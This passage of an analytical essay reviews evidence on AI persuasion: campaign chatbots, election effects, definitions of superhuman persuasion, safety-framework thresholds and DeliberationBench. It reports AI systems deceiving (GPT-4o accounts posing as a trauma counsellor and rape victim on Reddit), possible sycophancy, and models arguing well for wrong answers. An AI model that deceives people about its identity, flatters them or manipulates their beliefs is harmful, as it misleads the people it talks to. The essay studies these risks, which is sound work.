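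The median conversation in the American voter experiment lasted about six minutes, not an hour, so many of the 17,000 shorter exchanges might be long enough to persuade someone. If one in 25 of those people switched their vote, as in the experiment, the campaign would gain 680 votes for every million people it texted, or 0.07%. With a 10% response rate, it would gain 4,000. Either gain could decide a very close race, but both estimates are probably too high, because these voters aren't paid to read the messages and many who reply may already support the candidate.

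Campaign chatbots also lack much of what made AI persuasive in the experiments. Convos, another chatbot company, has its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and its founder told KERA that the long political text is over. The bots may use only campaign-approved material, and Vector has a second AI check each answer before sending it. A bot that writes short texts after a delay resembles the constrained AI, which was no more persuasive than a debater. Its remaining advantage over a debater is that it can talk to thousands of people at once.

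These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their vote, and they come from firms that sell the service. A campaign could test whether its texts change votes by randomly choosing which voters to text, but it would need about 8.5 million voters in each group, texted and untexted, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.068 percentage points in an evenly divided electorate.

Randomly assigning people after they reply would work much better. Software could assign each person to a chatbot that tries to persuade them or one that only answers factual questions about voting, and researchers could survey both groups after the election. Detecting a 4-point difference in how people voted would take about 2,450 survey responses per group. Vector had more than enough conversations to try this, although many people who texted with its chatbot would probably ignore the survey.

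### Why hasn't AI persuasion shown up in elections?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. If campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to superhuman persuasion, he reasons, we should be able to see it working. He found almost no sign of it in the 2026 midterms, foreign influence operations or social media. He attributes the gap to experiments being "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their views very strongly.

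His best evidence is the low response to campaign chatbots. (He also attributes the hour-long conversations to Parsi's campaign, but that figure came from Vector.) The rest of his evidence about the midterms has little to do with conversations. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who lost badly, accounted for about 90% of that spending. But viewers can't ask an ad questions or hear it answer their objections, so its failure is weak evidence about a chatbot that allows both.

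Polling errors are even weaker evidence. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, whereas polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Polls can miss by that much because they reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will vote, and an error that large would hide an effect of 0.07%. The last polls would also already include the effect of any earlier persuasion. Parsi's campaign and Vector are both Democratic, so someone could use the same polls to make an equally bad argument that chatbots worked.

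The foreign influence operations are better evidence about reach than about persuasion. OpenAI's first report on them described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports the view that attention is hard to get, but we can't tell from it how an audience would have reacted. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and the ones that nobody notices may be better. The same problem affects Tadepalli's observation that he sees no persuasive bots on social media, since he might not recognize a really persuasive bot as a bot.

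Tadepalli is right that success in a paid experiment doesn't imply influence over an election, but his evidence doesn't show that AI fails to persuade people who are listening. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a more defensible version of the argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts that AI can change people's minds in conversation, but thinks that getting their attention is harder than persuading them. He expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

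Getting people's attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign that texts strangers, but much less of one for a chatbot that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer that made its chatbot favour one side wouldn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation, and could reach the same people repeatedly. One conversation had little effect on opinions five to ten months later, but no follow-up has tested whether the effect also fades when someone has many such conversations over a year.

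## What would count as superhuman persuasion?

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, "which may lead to some very strange outcomes". In his post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces in full, he didn't define superhuman persuasion or suggest a test for it.

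People who agree about the experiments can therefore disagree about whether he was right. Hackenburg, lead author of the expert experiments, gave a talk on them titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?: The Science of Superhuman Persuasion* (2026). But in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI beat the experts and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median human and the median professional.

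### Four possible standards

"Superhuman" could mean at least four things:

| Standard | Evidence that would meet it | Do current experiments meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than an average person | A larger effect than ordinary people have in a randomised experiment | Yes, for political opinions in text conversations |
| Better than the best available humans in the same medium | A larger effect than proven experts who can work as they normally do | Mostly, but some kinds of expert are untested |
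| Better than organised human effort with its usual tools | More votes, sales or donations than a professional team gets with the same budget | Untested |
| Able to make people act against a firm decision | People do what they had committed not to do, much more often than a control group | Untested |

AI easily meets the first standard, beating random laypeople by 8.2 points. But most people have little practice at persuading strangers, so beating them doesn't make AI superhuman at persuasion, just as beating randomly chosen people at chess wouldn't make a program superhuman at chess.

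The results against champion debaters and professional canvassers come close to meeting the second. But the experiments left out top salespeople, negotiators and politicians, and didn't let anyone paste in prepared answers. They also tested persuasion only between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a text from a friend can be unusually effective.

There is no sign that the experts would have won by relying less on facts, which the AI has more of. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI still led them by 6.0 points (95% interval 4.4 to 7.6). However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so some may have told stories because they had run out of facts.

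The third standard compares the AI with a whole organisation, such as a charity with researchers, tested scripts, photographs, famous supporters and a list of past donors. For a fair test, experimenters could randomly divide a mailing list between an AI system and a human team with the same budget, then compare how much each raised.

An AI could win that contest even if it were worse than a good fundraiser in any single conversation. Suppose a human team raises £2 per conversation and has time for 5,000 conversations, while an AI raises 50p in each of 100,000. The team raises £10,000 and the AI £50,000. The third standard is therefore not just a harder version of the second. It is also becoming hard to test, because professional teams' usual tools now include AI.

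The fourth standard is closest to the view of the Manifold market's writer, who thought superhuman persuasion should mean getting someone to do what they have deliberately decided not to do. To test this, researchers could ask people to commit to refusing a request, pay them if they keep refusing, and randomly assign them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control.

The nearest existing evidence comes from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 106 Americans about a real decision in their lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and had GPT-5 argue against whichever option each person was leaning towards. People moved towards the model's side significantly more than a control group did. But they hadn't made firm decisions beforehand, and the researchers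 measured their ratings rather than what they went on to do.

The control group was also tiny, since the published totals imply that it had only nine people. GPT-5 always argued against a person's starting position, so regression to the mean would have looked like persuasion, and nine people are too few to measure that regression well.

### Is beating champions enough?

The case for calling the AI superhuman is that it beat some of the best people in the world at a task they had prepared for, on issues they had chosen, with money at stake. We call chess programs superhuman because they beat the best chess players, whether or not they can win at other games. Requiring an AI to be the best debater, fundraiser, diplomat and comedian would set a standard that no human meets.

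One objection is that these experiments don't test the ability people fear. Shifting a paid volunteer's opinion on the state pension age is very different from convincing an engineer to disable a safety system. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include mass campaigns, deception, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. He gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to its success in what he considers contrived experiments.

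I think the first side is right about the word, since beating champions would be a natural meaning of "superhuman at persuading strangers by text". But the second side is right about the worry, because beating champions tells us little about the rest of Linch's list. His own evidence is also weak, because the absence of visible effects may mean that few people have seriously tried to use AI this way, or that they couldn't get anyone's attention. Linch counts capturing attention as part of persuasion, so failing to capture it lowers his estimate of AI's ability. Someone with a narrower definition would call that a separate problem.

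The comparison with chess also exaggerates how dominant the AI is. A top chess program almost never loses to a person. The AI's average lead over elite debaters was 4.6 points, and individual results vary much more than that. Suppose changes in agreement follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the worked example of driving charges. If we pick one AI conversation and one debater conversation at random, the chance that the AI's had the larger effect is:

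probability = Φ(4.6 ÷ (23 × √2)) = Φ(0.14) = 0.56

Here Φ(0.14) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.14. The AI would do better in about 56 of every 100 pairs. That advantage is valuable to a campaign that holds thousands of conversations, but it doesn't mean the AI can persuade any given person.

Experiments may also understate what AI can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Linch compares two tests based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, which reached the 98th percentile of users using invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim.

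The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lying helped. The people on the forum had also asked for counterarguments, so in a sense they were volunteers. Still, a scammer's chatbot would lie about its identity, and the expert experiments weren't designed to test that kind of persuader.

### Voice and face-to-face conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues added "in text-based dialogue" to their title, conceding that they hadn't shown that AI would beat the same people over the phone or in person. Text still matters, since American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp.

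The new title still omits that the conversations were between strangers and that the humans had to type every word. The qualification is also missing at the end of the paper, which states that the question is "no longer whether AI can out-persuade humans". That question is still open for spoken conversation.

The AI's lead would probably shrink in a spoken debate. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people talk at roughly 150, and a listener can't take in 300 spoken words at once, so the AI would lose most of its speed advantage. When the researchers removed that advantage in text, the AI only tied with the debaters.

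People who meet in person can also use their tone of voice, body language and reputation, though these may matter less than we would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one recent study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. We can't infer from either finding how an AI would compare with a good human speaker.

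In the audio condition of a study by Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 24 people spoke with GPT-5 for four turns and heard its replies in a synthetic voice. Their opinions moved towards GPT-5's side more than the control group's did (p = 0.002). However, the control group had about nine people, and the researchers warn that they collected data from some groups at different times. Participants could also read a transcript during the conversation, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of speech.

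The audio condition had no human persuader, so it can't show whether AI or a human would be more persuasive. No experiment seems to have compared AI with expert humans in spoken conversation.

### How safety frameworks define dangerous persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion. A model would reach the highest threshold, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests, according to the text Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

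No published experiment suggests that AI is close to this. In the expert experiments, about half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. An average shift can include many people who weren't persuaded at all. Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message and sorted 84 of these records into two groups. The opinions of 44 people hardly changed, while those of the other 40 changed a lot early on and then partly changed back.

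Testing for such an extreme ability wouldn't take many people. If a model could convince only 95% of people, its chance of convincing 59 in a row would be less than 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Fifty-nine successes in a row would therefore be good evidence that it could convince more than 95% of people like them. The hard part would be finding something really against people's interests that researchers could ethically talk them into doing.

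OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with it in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

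Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI is still responsible too. He thinks persuasion should at least be among the capabilities the company is researching for possible inclusion.

I find this criticism convincing. Rules about campaigning can stop some customers from misusing a model, but OpenAI can't learn from them whether its next model is twice as persuasive as the last. A threshold gives a company a reason to measure persuasiveness before release, even if it expects a reassuring result.

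The removal was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 update as its current framework. By then the company had begun rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It isn't clear whether the new version will bring persuasion back.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses manipulation as a risk but doesn't set a threshold. It reports that AI writing can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that some real-world misuse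 had occurred but was not yet widespread.

European rules may also require OpenAI to consider the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how it follows the code.

Both company thresholds depend on how much harm a model could do, and neither requires it to beat a human. A model could out-argue every champion debater and still not meet the thresholds, while a moderately persuasive model could meet them if it influenced a very large number of people.

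### Is the influence legitimate?

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A con artist who fools one person in a hundred is doing something wrong, while a doctor who talks nearly every patient into taking a useful medicine is not, even though the doctor has far more influence.

In practice, people may be unable to check the reasons they are given. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Someone who is being misled can therefore feel that a conversation full of factual claims is honest.

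A chatbot can also influence people when nobody has asked it to. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about it taking over deliberately (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

DeliberationBench is an attempt to judge this kind of influence. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. The conversations covered 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots.

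The researchers then compared people's changes of opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens answers a set of questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the original questions again. The idea is that people who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

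Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The association was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who chatted about travel, so simply talking to a chatbot doesn't explain it. The researchers found no reliable difference between the six models.

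The AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, though, which is one of the main benefits of deliberation. The polls had reduced the average gap between the parties by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the AI conversations the gap was almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone from the other party is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

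This is encouraging evidence about ordinary chatbots, but it has limits. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, but it measures whether a model moves opinions in the same direction as deliberation. A model that lied could therefore score well if its lies happened to push people the same way, and one that told people something important that the poll's briefing materials had left out could score badly. The researchers acknowledge that the two processes may work differently, and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

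The result also doesn't carry over to a model instructed to win. In the incentivised quiz, Claude argued well for both right and wrong answers. If a model can move people towards either side of a question, at most one of those shifts can match the result of careful deliberation.
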